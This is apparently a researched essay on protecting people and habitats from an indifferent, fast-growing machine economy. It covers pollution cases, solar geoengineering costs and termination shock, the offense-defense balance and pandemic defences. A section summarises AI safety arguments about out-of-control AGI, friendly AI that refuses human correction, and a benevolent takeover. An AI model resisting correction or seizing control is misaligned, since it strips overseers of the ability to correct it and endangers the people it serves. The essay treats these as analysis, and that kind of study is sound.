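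A rule can also go wrong by leaving people out. Qiang and colleagues found that catalytic equipment on a new turbine prevents damage worth about 1.5 times its cost over 30 years, if everyone is counted. Counting only people in Mississippi lowers the ratio to less than 0.3, and counting everyone for only the first year lowers it to about 0.18. A state that considers only its own residents and the turbine's short stay would reject equipment that is worth having.

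Valuing lives by lost earnings would be especially dangerous in an economy that no longer needed human labour. If machines did all the work, most people would have no wages to lose, so the rule would put the cost of their deaths at zero in every country. A government that used the rule could reach that conclusion by accident, while a growth maximizer would reach it even without the rule.

### When weak people did get protection

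Racial differences in exposure to fine particles have narrowed in the United States. In *What Caused Racial Disparities in Particulate Exposure to Fall?*, Currie, Voorheis and Walker (2023) linked census records to satellite measurements of pollution. They attribute over 60% of the narrowing since 2000 to the Clean Air Act, under which air quality improved more in areas with larger Black populations.

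This is compatible with the findings of Tessum and colleagues, who measured the gap that remained, while Currie and colleagues explained why it had shrunk. The places that fail the Clean Air Act's standards, and so face its strictest rules, often have larger Black populations. People with little influence over a local factory therefore benefited from national rules that many more voters wanted for themselves.

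Boyd reports that nearly 92% of deaths from pollution happen in low- and middle-income countries. Most of that share reflects population, because those countries have about 84% of the world's people. Differences within countries, such as between a smelter town and the capital, are often much larger.

### Workers, customers and neighbours

These four cases are well known because protection failed, and the places where it succeeded attract less attention, so the cases don't show that powerful owners always ruin weak people's land. The cost of protection also varied. Evacuating Rongelap would have cost almost nothing and the filters in Southaven relatively little, but the last reductions in Louisiana may have been expensive, and nobody has shown that Nauru could be restored at the estimated price.

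An economy that depends on human workers and customers in general can still treat some of them as dispensable. The polluters in all four cases needed people, but not the particular people they harmed. The phosphate commission needed farmers to buy fertilizer, and the chemical plants needed operators. But the commission brought in labourers from China and other islands, and the US Navy had no use for the residents of Rongelap.

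A machine economy could treat everyone that way. It would have no human workers to strike and no human customers to boycott it, so people would need another way to make it pay for abatement. Past cases give little reason to expect an indifferent owner to pay voluntarily, even if abatement costs only a few percent of output.

But human-centered owners might be in a much stronger position than the Banabans were. They would have their own capable AI and, at least at first, perhaps most of the world's industry. They could inspect a growth maximizer's factories and punish it for polluting if they made the rules while they could still enforce them.

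## Could solar geoengineering keep the climate livable cheaply?

Inspectors could make a growth maximizer filter its smoke, but waste heat can't be filtered. If human-centered owners could not limit everyone's energy use, they might instead cool the Earth through *solar geoengineering*, which means reflecting or blocking a small part of the sunlight. This could probably hold off a degree or two of warming for very little money. But industry that doubled every year would soon produce more heat than the best-studied method could offset.

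### How particles cool the surface

*Stratospheric aerosol injection* copies the way large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, it threw 7 to 8 million tonnes of sulfur into the stratosphere, the dry layer of air that begins about 17 kilometres up in the tropics and lower near the poles. The sulfur formed tiny droplets of sulfuric acid, which reflected some sunlight back into space. The following year the Earth was about half a degree cooler. Aircraft could release sulfur dioxide at the same height.

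Rain washes particles out of the lower air within days. The stratosphere has no rain, so particles released there last one to two years, according to *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*, an article from the solar geoengineering information site SRM360. High winds spread the particles around the world before they sink into the lower air. Aircraft would therefore have to keep releasing more for as long as anyone wanted the cooling. Cooling the Earth by 1°C would take about 12 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year.

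Most aircraft can't fly above about 13 kilometres. For *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years*, Smith and Wagner (2018) consulted aircraft and engine makers and found that no existing aircraft could carry a heavy load to 20 kilometres, even with extensive changes. Rockets, balloons and large guns could, but at ten or more times the cost per tonne. Smith and Wagner therefore sketched a new aircraft about as heavy as a mid-sized airliner, with twice the wing area and four engines instead of two. It would carry 25 tonnes of molten sulfur and burn it on board to make sulfur dioxide. This halves the load compared with carrying sulfur dioxide, because half the gas's weight is oxygen, which the aircraft would take from the air.

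### What the estimates cover

In Smith and Wagner's plan, eight aircraft make about 4,000 flights in the first year. By the fifteenth year, 95 aircraft make 60,000 flights and release 3 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide, enough for 0.3°C of cooling. Each tonne costs about $1,400 to deliver. The programme costs an average of $2.25 billion a year, and sulfur accounts for 3% of that cost.

This low average pays for a small amount of cooling. Smith (2020), in *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100*, estimated that larger programmes would cost about $18 billion a year for each degree of warming avoided. This is roughly consistent with the last year of the earlier plan, which works out at $14 billion per degree.

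Both figures cover only direct costs. Smith and Wagner left out the cost of monitoring, which they called highly speculative. They noted that other researchers had used $3 billion a year, the entire budget of the US government's global change research programme, as a rough stand-in. Adding that would more than double the average annual cost. Legal Planet's *Don't Believe Everything That You Read* (2018) objected that the relevant costs include more than deployment, and Wagner agreed. Nobody has a good estimate of the damage from side effects or the potential cost of compensating the people harmed. Smith's later aircraft would also carry a different kind of particle, which nobody has chosen yet.

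### Offsetting the waste heat of a larger economy

Sixty times today's energy use would warm the Earth by roughly 2°C through waste heat alone. At Smith's price, offsetting that would cost:

2 × $18 billion = $36 billion a year ≈ 0.03% of today's world output.

If output had also grown sixtyfold, the cost would be a far smaller share of it. Human-centered owners with only 1% of that larger economy could pay the whole bill with 0.05% of their output. That handicap would be too small to matter, even though the growth maximizers would benefit from the cooling without paying for it.

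Continued industrial growth is a problem because each doubling of waste heat requires twice as much cooling. Niemeier and Timmreck (2015), in *What is the limit of climate engineering by stratospheric injection of SO2?*, simulated injecting different amounts of sulfur into the stratosphere. Ten million tonnes a year reduced the energy the Earth takes in by 2 watts per square metre, but ten times as much reduced it by only 8.5.

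As aircraft keep adding sulfur, the particles become less effective because many of the new droplets stick to older ones and form larger droplets. Large droplets reflect less sunlight per tonne than small ones and fall out of the stratosphere sooner. They also trap some of the heat leaving the Earth, and this warming rises in proportion to the dose.

Niemeier and Timmreck fitted a curve to their results:

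cooling = 65 × exp(−(2,246 ÷ *x*)^0.23),

where *x* is millions of tonnes of sulfur a year and the cooling is in watts per square metre. The table applies their curve to waste heat, assuming that every tonne of sulfur dioxide still costs $1,400 to deliver.

| Energy use | Waste heat to offset (watts per square metre) | Sulfur needed each year | Flights each year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
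| 60 times today's | 2.4 | 12.5 million tonnes | 500,000 | $35 billion |
| 120 times | 4.8 | 35 million tonnes | 1.4 million | $100 billion |
| 240 times | 9.6 | 134 million tonnes | 5.4 million | $375 billion |

The first doubling nearly triples the sulfur needed, and the second nearly quadruples it. The dose in the last row is higher than any that Niemeier and Timmreck simulated, and it would take more sulfur than the world now produces. The cost would still be only about 0.3% of today's economic output, so owners would face chemical problems long before they ran out of money.

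The limit could be much lower. *Sensitivity of the radiative forcing by stratospheric sulfur geoengineering* (Kleinschmitt, Boucher and Platt, 2018) used another model, in which continuous injection at the equator never produced more than 2 watts per square metre of cooling, whatever the dose. If that is right, equatorial sulfur could not offset even the first row of the table.

Niemeier and Timmreck found that releasing the sulfur at 24 kilometres instead of 19 made it 50% more effective, because the droplets took longer to fall. But lifting a tonne to 25 kilometres would cost at least three times as much, and the cheapest method would cost about $71 billion a year per degree, according to Physics World. An owner who had reached the limit at 20 kilometres might be willing to pay that.

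The table also leaves out people's other effects on the climate, chiefly greenhouse gases, which together add about 2.7 watts per square metre after subtracting the cooling from air pollution. If aircraft were already offsetting that warming, offsetting the first row's waste heat too would take an additional 24 million tonnes of sulfur a year instead of 12.5 million.

If people can live with 2°C of waste-heat warming and use the largest simulated dose to offset the rest, energy use could grow to about 270 times today's level instead of 60 times. The difference is a little over two doublings, which would give people another half century at 3% growth, or about two more years if industry doubled every year.

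### What cooling does not repair

Robock, Marquardt and colleagues (2009), in *Benefits, risks, and costs of stratospheric geoengineering*, expected sulfur to slow sea level rise and stop ice from melting, but also to cause regional droughts and damage the ozone layer. Sulfur would not address ocean acidification, which is caused by dissolved carbon dioxide, and this is a serious gap if industry runs on coal. An economy that used only solar and nuclear power would add little acid to the sea, though it would still have plenty of waste heat to offset.

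Solar geoengineering would reduce average rainfall, because less sunlight at the surface means less evaporation. Niemeier and Timmreck estimated that 5.5 watts per square metre of cooling would cut the world's rain by about 6%, more than the warming it offset would have added. At 2.4 watts per square metre, the cut would be a little under 3%. Some farmers would lose much more rain than that and others would gain some, but nobody can yet reliably predict which.

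After Pinatubo, ozone near the poles fell by about 10%. Models of programmes that use 2 to 6 million tonnes of sulfur a year show polar ozone losses of 5 to 10%. The nearest comparisons for the doses in the lower rows of the table are simulations of eruptions far larger than any in recorded history.

The sulfur also falls back to the surface. The 12.5 million tonnes in the first row is about a quarter of the sulfur that people released worldwide in 2010. Spread over the whole planet, it would do less harm than the same amount from city chimneys, but it would add to acid rain and fine particles. Geoengineering would not change the amount of lead in the soil or chemicals in the groundwater.

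Another problem is that waste heat is released where the machines are. The particles spread over the whole Earth, so they could bring the average temperature back to normal while industrial regions stayed too hot and other places became too cold. People living near the factories would still have to move or stay indoors in hot weather.

### What happens if the flights stop

If a large programme stopped suddenly, most of the warming it had been offsetting would return quickly, which researchers call *termination shock*. In *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, Parker and Irvine (2018) pointed out that hardly anyone had studied how likely this was, although many had studied how bad it would be.

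If the flights stopped, two delays would slow the warming. About 92% of the particles would still be in the stratosphere after a month, and half of them would take more than eight months to leave. The oceans would then take time to warm. After a sudden change in the Earth's energy balance, about a quarter of the eventual warming arrives within a year and half within a decade. If aircraft had been offsetting 2°C of warming, the temperature would rise by roughly 1°C in about the first ten years after they stopped. That is twice the fastest rate that climate models show for very high greenhouse gas emissions, and farmers and wildlife would have little time to adapt.

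Parker and Irvine argued that the delays make the shock fairly easy to prevent, since anyone with suitable aircraft could resume the flights within a few months. They recommended that several countries keep spare fleets. A complete second fleet for the first row of the table would be about 750 aircraft. At Smith and Wagner's price of $100 million each, it would cost $75 billion, less than 0.1% of one year's world output.

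Few disasters would make the flights unaffordable. Parker and Irvine calculated that world output would have to fall by more than 90% before even an expensive programme cost the 20 largest economies more than 1% of their remaining output. By comparison, the Second World War cut Europe's output by 21%. They also thought that opponents of the programme would seldom want to end it suddenly, just as opponents of a nuclear power station would not want it to melt down.

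Backup aircraft would be much less useful in a disaster that disabled every country able to fly them. Parker and Irvine acknowledged that a nuclear war or a terrible pandemic could do this, and that the survivors would then face rapid warming when they were least able to cope with it. They cited Seth Baum and colleagues, who had argued that the combination might turn a catastrophe into human extinction. A cyberattack might also ground a whole fleet at once.

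Their reassurance about motives depends on everyone with power suffering from the shock. A growth maximizer would hardly suffer, so it would lack the usual reason not to attack the fleet. It would still have to keep every fleet in the world grounded for many months, which would be close to winning a war. Backup fleets therefore seem worth their cost even against a hostile owner, provided the fleets don't share software.

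Phasing out the cooling gradually enough to keep warming to 0.2°C per decade would take about 50 years for each degree, or a century for 2°C. If a region were suffering badly from changed rainfall, it might have to put up with the programme for generations. Parker and Irvine also worried about this, especially where the people affected are poor and have little political influence.

### Who sets the temperature?

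Countries have an incentive to free ride on emissions cuts, because each would like the others to pay. The economist Martin Weitzman described solar geoengineering as the reverse, a *free driver* problem. If cooling costs a country much less than it gains, the country that wants the most cooling will supply it, and every other country will be cooled by the same amount. Suppose one country wants 1°C of cooling, a second wants 0.5°C and a third wants none. If nobody restrains the first, all three get 1°C.

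The number of countries that could be the free driver depends on the programme's size. Smith and Wagner noted that around 50 countries have military budgets of more than $3 billion, enough to pay for their small plan. Smith later concluded that only large economies, or groups that included one, could cool the planet on a scale that mattered. A country would also need to keep thousands of flights going while others objected. Smith and Wagner didn't think anyone could do this in secret, partly because the best bases lie at latitudes from Texas to Uruguay.

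A country that didn't want the cooling might try to cancel it. *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (Parker, Horton and Keith, 2018) examines two ways of doing this, called *counter-geoengineering*, neither of which has been built. The country could release something that warms the Earth, such as a powerful greenhouse gas, or remove the reflecting particles, perhaps by spraying a substance that makes them clump together and fall.

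They used a simple game to show how the threat could work. In an example with made-up numbers, country A gains 3 from cooling and country B loses 3. If A cools and B cancels it, both lose 1 through wasted effort and side effects. Once A has started, B would rather lose 1 than 3, so it cancels the cooling. A can foresee this and would rather gain nothing than lose 1, so B's threat is enough to keep it from ever starting.

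The veto works only if A believes the threat. Parker and colleagues gave three requirements: countering must be cheap compared with the harm it prevents, its side effects must be tolerable, and the warming agent must not last much longer than the particles it cancels. Sulfur hexafluoride, an extremely strong greenhouse gas, fails the last requirement because it stays in the air for over 3,000 years. They compared its large-scale use to a doomsday device and warned that countries with both technologies might drift into brinkmanship.

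In 2019, Daniel Heyen, Joshua Horton and Juan Moreno-Cruz published a fuller model, in which countries choose how much to cool or warm and can also sign treaties. The ability to counter another country's cooling always prevented the free driver from getting the temperature it wanted. Countries might instead agree on how much cooling to have or agree to do nothing. They might also fight, with one side paying to cool the climate and the other paying to warm it. The outcome depended mostly on how far apart their preferred temperatures were.

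### An owner who does not care about the climate

All these models assume that each side wants a particular climate, but a growth maximizer doesn't, which in one respect makes it easier to deal with than another country. It has little reason to cancel the cooling, because offsetting 2.4 watts per square metre of warming would take only about 2% of the sunlight from its solar panels. If its industry doubled every year, this loss would set it back by about ten days, and its rivals' panels would lose just as much. Human-centered owners could act as the free driver without needing its money or consent.

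A machine economy might seriously threaten to heat the planet unless it was given another country's chip plants, a threat that would be absurd coming from a country full of farmers. Parker and colleagues' conditions make counter-geoengineering less likely among countries whose own people would suffer from it. An owner with nobody to protect could ignore the side effects and choose the warming agent that lasts longest.

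By a rough calculation, cancelling 2.4 watts per square metre of cooling would take about 110 million tonnes of sulfur hexafluoride, more than 10,000 times the amount that now escapes into the air each year. At $10 per kilogram, that would cost over $1 trillion. No country today could make that much quickly or hide the factories. An economy a hundred times as large might find it easy. If it released the gas, people would have to offset the extra warming for thousands of years or find a way to remove it.

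An indifferent owner could overwhelm the cooling simply by continuing to grow, without threatening anybody. Cheap cooling may encourage this, because human-centered owners who could offset this year's heat would feel less pressure to insist on a limit for next year's. They would do better to demand the limit first and use the aircraft for cooling until it took effect.

### Shading the Earth from space

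A sunshade in space would avoid the sulfur and would not lose effectiveness as it grew. In 2006 the astronomer Roger Angel proposed a cloud of about 20 trillion thin, transparent discs, each weighing a gram. They would float about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, near the point between the Earth and the Sun where gravity keeps an object in step with the Earth's orbit. The discs would bend light away from the Earth instead of absorbing it, so sunlight would push them less. Together they would keep 1.8% of sunlight from reaching the Earth.

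Angel estimated that a shade lasting 50 years would cost a few trillion dollars. Offsetting the waste heat of sixtyfold energy use would require blocking about 1% of sunlight, which would take 11 million tonnes of discs. At his prices, that would cost very roughly $40 billion a year, about the same as the aircraft. But he assumed that giant electromagnetic launchers would cut transport costs to $50 per kilogram, and rocket launches still cost well over $1,000 per kilogram just to reach a low orbit.

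Twice as much heat would need twice as many discs. A shade that blocked 10% of the sunlight could offset 600 times today's energy use, and crops would still get 90% of their light. If industry doubled every year, this would gain people three or four years. The discs would weigh about 110 million tonnes, far more than today's rockets could launch, but launching them would be a small job for an economy already moving its factories into space. Owners who expect that move should probably plan on a shade for long-term defence and use aircraft only until it is ready.

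If the sunshade failed, full sunlight would return at once, without the months of warning that fading particles give. Trillions of discs would be unlikely to fail at the same time unless they shared a software fault. Parker and colleagues also noted that similar equipment could increase the sunlight reaching the Earth, so anyone able to build a sunshade could probably also build equipment to warm the planet.

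### Trials, companies and bans in 2026

No one has tried to cool the Earth on a scale that could affect the climate. Make Sunsets, a small American company, releases sulfur dioxide from weather balloons and sells "cooling credits" to pay for it. Stardust, an Israeli-American company founded by physicists, has raised $75 million to develop its own reflective particle, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). It hopes to sell a complete system to governments. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported in March that the company planned outdoor experiments as early as April, and that critics such as Douglas MacMartin, a geoengineering researcher at Cornell, thought it was moving far too fast and was too secretive about its materials. Eight years earlier, Smith and Wagner argued that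 profit should play no part in decisions about solar geoengineering.

In 2025 a British government agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor tests. Harvard researchers had cancelled a long-planned balloon experiment in 2024 after years of opposition.

Rules on solar geoengineering are patchy. Countries in the United Nations biodiversity convention have agreed to what amounts to a moratorium on large-scale use, but IO+ notes that the agreement does not explicitly forbid small commercial research. Mexico announced a ban in 2023 after Make Sunsets launched balloons there. Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. These laws might stop a start-up but would do little to stop a major power or an owner with its own airfields.

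Hundreds of researchers have signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding of solar geoengineering work. Others have become more open about it. Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes an October meeting in Reykjavik where more than 250 people were still deeply divided over money, governance and whether anyone should deploy the technology.

In *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, Gruener (2026) wrote that after six decades of research, nobody can say whether the world could ever use stratospheric particles responsibly. Her plan for finding out lists 45 research activities. SRM360 expects a fleet of aircraft for global cooling to take at least two decades to develop and build, while industry that doubled every year would reach sixty times today's energy use in about six years. Automated factories could presumably build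 the aircraft much faster, but it would still take years of rainfall observations to learn how the particles had affected the monsoon.

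## Is it cheaper to ruin a habitat than to defend it?

An owner who wanted to hurt people could heat the planet, poison their water or attack their crops. Whether people could defend themselves depends on how the cost of doing harm compares with the cost of preventing it, which scholars of war call the *offense-defense balance*. Nobody has measured this balance for a whole habitat, but simple arithmetic shows how far it would have to favor offense before a large majority could no longer afford to defend itself. The arithmetic is quite different for unintended pollution.

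### Measuring the balance

The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones measured the balance between offence and defence as a ratio of spending. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat a neighbour that has spent $1 million on defence, the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* similarly compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Both definitions are about conquering land, but the same comparison works for other kinds of harm.

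The *cost-exchange ratio* is what a defender must spend to cancel one unit of an attacker's spending, so a high ratio is bad for the defender. A balance of 3:1 means a cost-exchange ratio of one third. The ratio depends heavily on the choice of defence. An Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone costs about $35,000. Shooting it down with a $4 million Patriot missile gives a ratio of more than 100. Ukraine also uses small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each, which give a ratio of about one tenth if they hit.

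*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that which side the balance favours matters less than whether technology and policy can shift it towards defence. That is sensible advice for governments, but competing owners also need to know how much defence would cost. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists ways AI could help either side but leaves measuring them to future research.

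### Why more spending can help either side

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when an attacker and a defender both spend more. One of its examples is software with a fixed number of unknown flaws. The attacker and the defender each search for flaws at random, and the attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found and fixed it.

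Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side finds one, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average, because there is a one in ten chance that both found the same one. If each side finds five, the attacker has 2.5. If each finds nine, the attacker has 0.9 again, and if each finds all ten, it has none. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of invasions. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half a border, so finishing the wall much more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, and Germany invaded through that gap in 1940.

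This pattern appears when there are a limited number of ways to attack and the defender can eventually block them all. Missile defence probably doesn't work like this, because interceptors miss and can get in each other's way. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting and the defender fires one at each missile, an average of 2 missiles get through in an attack of 10, and 200 in an attack of 1,000.

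The defender could fire more interceptors at each missile. To keep the average number of hits below one, it would need two interceptors per missile against ten missiles, five against 1,000, and nine against a million. If interceptors and missiles cost the same, the cost-exchange ratio would rise from 2 to 9 as the attack grew 100,000-fold. A large economy might be able to afford that, provided the interceptors' misses were independent of one another.

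A habitat is partly like the software, because it has a limited number of buildings, farms and water systems to protect, and that number wouldn't double every year along with industry. If protecting them all cost 10% of world output today, it would cost about 0.3% after five doublings of output. But the software example assumes that no new flaws appear. A machine economy would keep inventing chemicals and machines, some of them harmful in new ways, and defenders would have to find protections faster than new harms appeared.

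### What it would cost to block an attack

Suppose attackers hold 1% of the world's resources and spend all of it on harm, while defenders hold the other 99%. At a cost-exchange ratio of 1, the defenders must match the attackers' spending, which takes about 1% of their own resources. At a ratio of 10 it takes about 10%, and at 99 it takes everything. In general:

share that defenders must spend = ratio × attackers' spending ÷ defenders' resources.

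| Attackers' share of resources | Defenders spend, at a ratio of 1 | Defenders spend, at a ratio of 10 | Ratio at which defence takes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 99 |
| 10% | 11% | More than they have | 9 |
| 50% | 100% | More than they have | 1 |

These figures are only an illustration. They assume the ratio stays the same however much each side spends, and that the defenders know what to spend on.

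Attackers who spend everything on harm also have nothing left to invest. Suppose either side could double its resources in a year by reinvesting all of them. At a ratio of 10, defenders who started with 99% of all resources would still grow by about 90% in the first year, while the attackers would not grow. Defence would take about 5% of the defenders' resources after one year and 0.4% after five.

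An attack that the defenders can block is therefore usually a poor way to slow them down. It puts the attackers ahead only if it uses up a larger fraction of the defenders' resources than of their own. The last column of the table shows the ratio of defenders' spending to attackers' spending at which the two fractions are equal. Attackers with 1% of resources would need a ratio above 99, but attackers with half could gain from any ratio above 1. A growth maximizer would have more reason to attack as its share of the economy increased.

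A weakness of this argument is that attackers could grow normally for years and then convert all their factories to weapons at once. They would give up nothing until then, while defenders would have to pay for defences the whole time to be ready. If the defenders could see the conversion begin and build just as quickly, they could also wait, so early warning could save them a lot of money.

Wars over land usually give the attacker a reason to hold back. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) models an invader whose efforts damage the territory it hopes to win, which makes victory worth less. A growth maximizer would want to keep mines and power stations intact but would lose nothing it valued if the farms failed.

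Even a successful defence may be expensive to maintain. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that countries are best off when defence is much easier than attack, because small forces are then enough to keep the peace. They are worst off when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterring an attack takes large forces and any war is big. When attackers have a very large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be quick and less destructive. But for people who could not survive losing a war, the danger probably keeps rising with the attacker's advantage.

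### Who pays for by-product damage?

The cost-exchange ratio compares an attacker's spending with a defender's, so it doesn't work when habitat degradation is a by-product that costs the polluter nothing extra. In that case, who pays for the cleanup matters instead.

Suppose again that cleanup costs 2% of total output and that the defenders pay for all of it, both for their own factories and for the polluters' damage. If the polluters held 99% of the economy, the bill would be twice the defenders' entire output.

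| Polluters' share of the economy | Defenders pay for the polluters' damage | Defenders' total, including their own cleanup | Defenders' total if every owner pays for its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 90% | 18% | 20% | 2% |
| 99% | 198% | 200% | 2% |

A law that made every owner pay would cut the total in the last row from 200% to 2%. Better filters that halved the cost of cleaning up would cut it only to 100% if the defenders still paid for everyone.

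Making polluters pay would also give them a reason to look for cleaner methods. If their rivals paid instead, polluters would have no such reason, and they might even choose the dirtiest process to weaken a competitor at almost no cost to themselves.

Someone would have to enforce the law. A polluter that ignored it would save 2% of its output. If inspectors caught only one such polluter in ten, the fine would have to exceed 20% of output to make cheating unprofitable. A strong government could collect such a fine from a company, but it would have much more trouble collecting it from an owner with half the world's industry and an army of robots.

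### The case that attackers have the advantage

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argued that good AI systems would often fail to protect people from dangerous ones. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can.) He argued that attack is sometimes easier than defence, that the good systems would have limited resources, and that people might not trust them enough to let them act. In some cases the only adequate defence would be to stop anyone from building the dangerous system.

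Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. He thought three drastic measures might work, but considered them all unlikely to happen. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, rely on friendly AI that did not let them correct it, or build an enormous defence system after a first AI catastrophe.

He was writing about AI that nobody controls, but much of his argument also applies to obedient AI with an indifferent owner. Human-centered owners who distrust their AI might still insist on approving every step, and so respond too late to a growth maximizer that lets its AI act freely, even if they have plenty of money. But resources should be less of a problem for owners who start with most of the world's industry. Friendly AI that refuses correction is not an option if every AI does what its owner wants.

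Michael Nielsen (2025), a scientist at the Astera Institute, also thought that control was not the central issue. He argued that the basic danger is that very advanced AI would give its users great power and make dangerous technologies easier to develop. In his view, much of the work on making AI obedient speeds up progress towards those technologies without making the world less vulnerable to them.

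*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) points out that defenders also have to obey the law. An AI that works for a security company can do little outside its clients' systems. One that works for the police can act only after someone breaks a law, and only in its own country. An army can act abroad but may start a war. Attackers, by contrast, can steal money and computers, although defenders who obey the law may gain public trust and help from governments.

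Legal limits make it especially hard to defend a habitat, because ruining one may be legal. Mississippi regulators told xAI that it needed no permit for its temporary turbines, so even a very capable AI police force would have had no clear reason to intervene.

Another argument by otto.barten and Martin is that if attackers can win completely in one area, such as disease, strong defences elsewhere don't matter. They called this the "single domain theorem", although it follows almost directly from what winning completely means. They rated biological attack as much easier than defence and cyberattack as moderately easier, and said that whether physical attack is easier depends on the circumstances. These ratings are speculative, and they wrote the analysis partly with AI. They concluded that the overall balance was uncertain.

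### Numbers, early action and prevention

One reply to these arguments is that a large majority can win even if defence is inefficient. With 99% of the resources, defenders could spend 50 times as much as the attackers and still have about half of their resources left. But this works only if an effective defence exists. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that some uses of AI may favour attack so strongly that better or more numerous defensive systems would not help. For instance, an excellent AI model of proteins might not make it easy to find a cure for a poison that a somewhat weaker model helped design.

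Defenders could also act early. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that if the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest could equip buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. He seems right about what automated industry could build, but somebody would still have to order the equipment. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) likewise points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's finding helps defenders only if they invest.

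The majority could also inspect potential attackers instead of guarding every possible target. Suppose that inspecting a factory costs 10% of what it produces. If the suspects own 1% of industry, inspecting all of it would cost the other owners about 0.1% of their output. Blocking an all-out attack would cost them about 10% if defense costs ten times as much as attack. The saving disappears if nobody knows who the potential attackers are, because inspecting every factory would also cost 10% of output.

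Real inspections can be much cheaper than that. The International Atomic Energy Agency spends very roughly $200 million a year, or about 0.15% of what the world's nuclear power stations earn, checking that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks have probably helped keep the number of nuclear-armed countries down to nine. They did not stop North Korea, which expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors can give warning, but someone has to be willing and able to act on it.

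Prevention may be the only one of these replies that works for long. In a comment on otto.barten and Martin's analysis, Seth Herd, another AI safety researcher, wrote that such defences might hold against AGI but not against far more inventive AI, so they would make people safer for only months or years. He thought the only lasting solutions were probably to keep dangerous AI from spreading or to have someone benevolent take over. A takeover would leave people with little protection if they were wrong about that person. Stopping the spread seems better, but it requires enough power to enforce the rules. If human-centered owners waited until growth maximizers held half the economy, demanding inspections could start the war they wanted to avoid.

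### Damage that cannot be undone

Defenders can tolerate occasional failures if the damage is reversible. Smoke clears within days or weeks once the burning stops, and people can clean many rivers. But topsoil can take centuries to form again, and extinct species don't return.

The cost-exchange ratio can keep rising as long as the damage lasts. If an attacker spent $1 trillion on sulfur hexafluoride to heat the planet, offsetting the warming with aircraft might cost $65 billion a year. The defenders' total spending would pass the attacker's after about fifteen years, and the gas would stay in the air for over 3,000 years.

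If one failure would kill everyone, even a small annual risk adds up:

| Chance of fatal failure each year | Total risk over 10 years | Total risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The cost of cutting the annual risk from 1% to 0.1% depends on how the defence works. If an extra layer would stop nine tenths of the attacks that got past the others, adding it would be enough. The multi-layered defence that otto.barten and Martin recommend relies on this effect. However, an intelligent attacker would look for a route through all the layers, and layers that share software might fail together. If risk were instead inversely proportional to spending, the same improvement would require ten times the current spending.

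Ending the competition sooner would also help. A 1% annual risk over ten years gives about the same total risk as a 0.1% annual risk over a century, so a majority that could disarm its rivals within a decade would need a much less reliable defence than one that expected to hold them off indefinitely.

People could also prepare to recover from a failure. They could survive a lost harvest if they had stored enough food to last until the next one, and seed banks could help farmers start again. If such preparations made nine out of ten otherwise fatal failures survivable, they would reduce the risk of extinction as much as making the defences fail a tenth as often.

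Recovery would be hardest from a germ attack. An attacker who poisons one river must pay again to poison the next, but a germ spreads at no further cost to the attacker, so the cost-exchange ratio could be far above 99. Garfinkel and Dafoe left germ attacks to future work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

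## What would it cost to protect people from pandemics?

Dangerous germs can come from nature or from an attacker, so defenders need measures that slow any contagious disease, including new ones. Equipping the United States with the main measures would cost roughly 1% of one year's economic output. The effectiveness of the most expensive measure, cleaner indoor air, is much less certain.

### How defences multiply

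The *basic reproduction number* is the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody is immune. The *effective reproduction number*, or *R*, is the same average once people have some immunity or take precautions. An outbreak grows while *R* is above 1. If *R* stays below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last, and the outbreak eventually ends with a total of:

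total cases = starting cases ÷ (1 − *R*).

An outbreak that starts with 1,000 cases would reach about 3,000 if *R* were two thirds, and 10,000 if it were 0.9. With *R* at exactly 1, it would continue until enough people became immune.

Measles is the usual test for a defence because it is one of the most contagious diseases known, with a basic reproduction number usually given as 12 to 18. *Modeling and Characterizing the Growth of the Texas–New Mexico Measles Outbreak* cites an estimate that immunisation cut the number from 12.8 to 2.85, which is still enough for an outbreak to grow.

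Defences multiply if each works equally well on the infections that the others miss. If cleaner air prevents half of all infections and quarantine prevents half of the rest, a quarter remain. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin suggested that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, telling people immediately that they were infected could cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system could cut it 1.5-fold:

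4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

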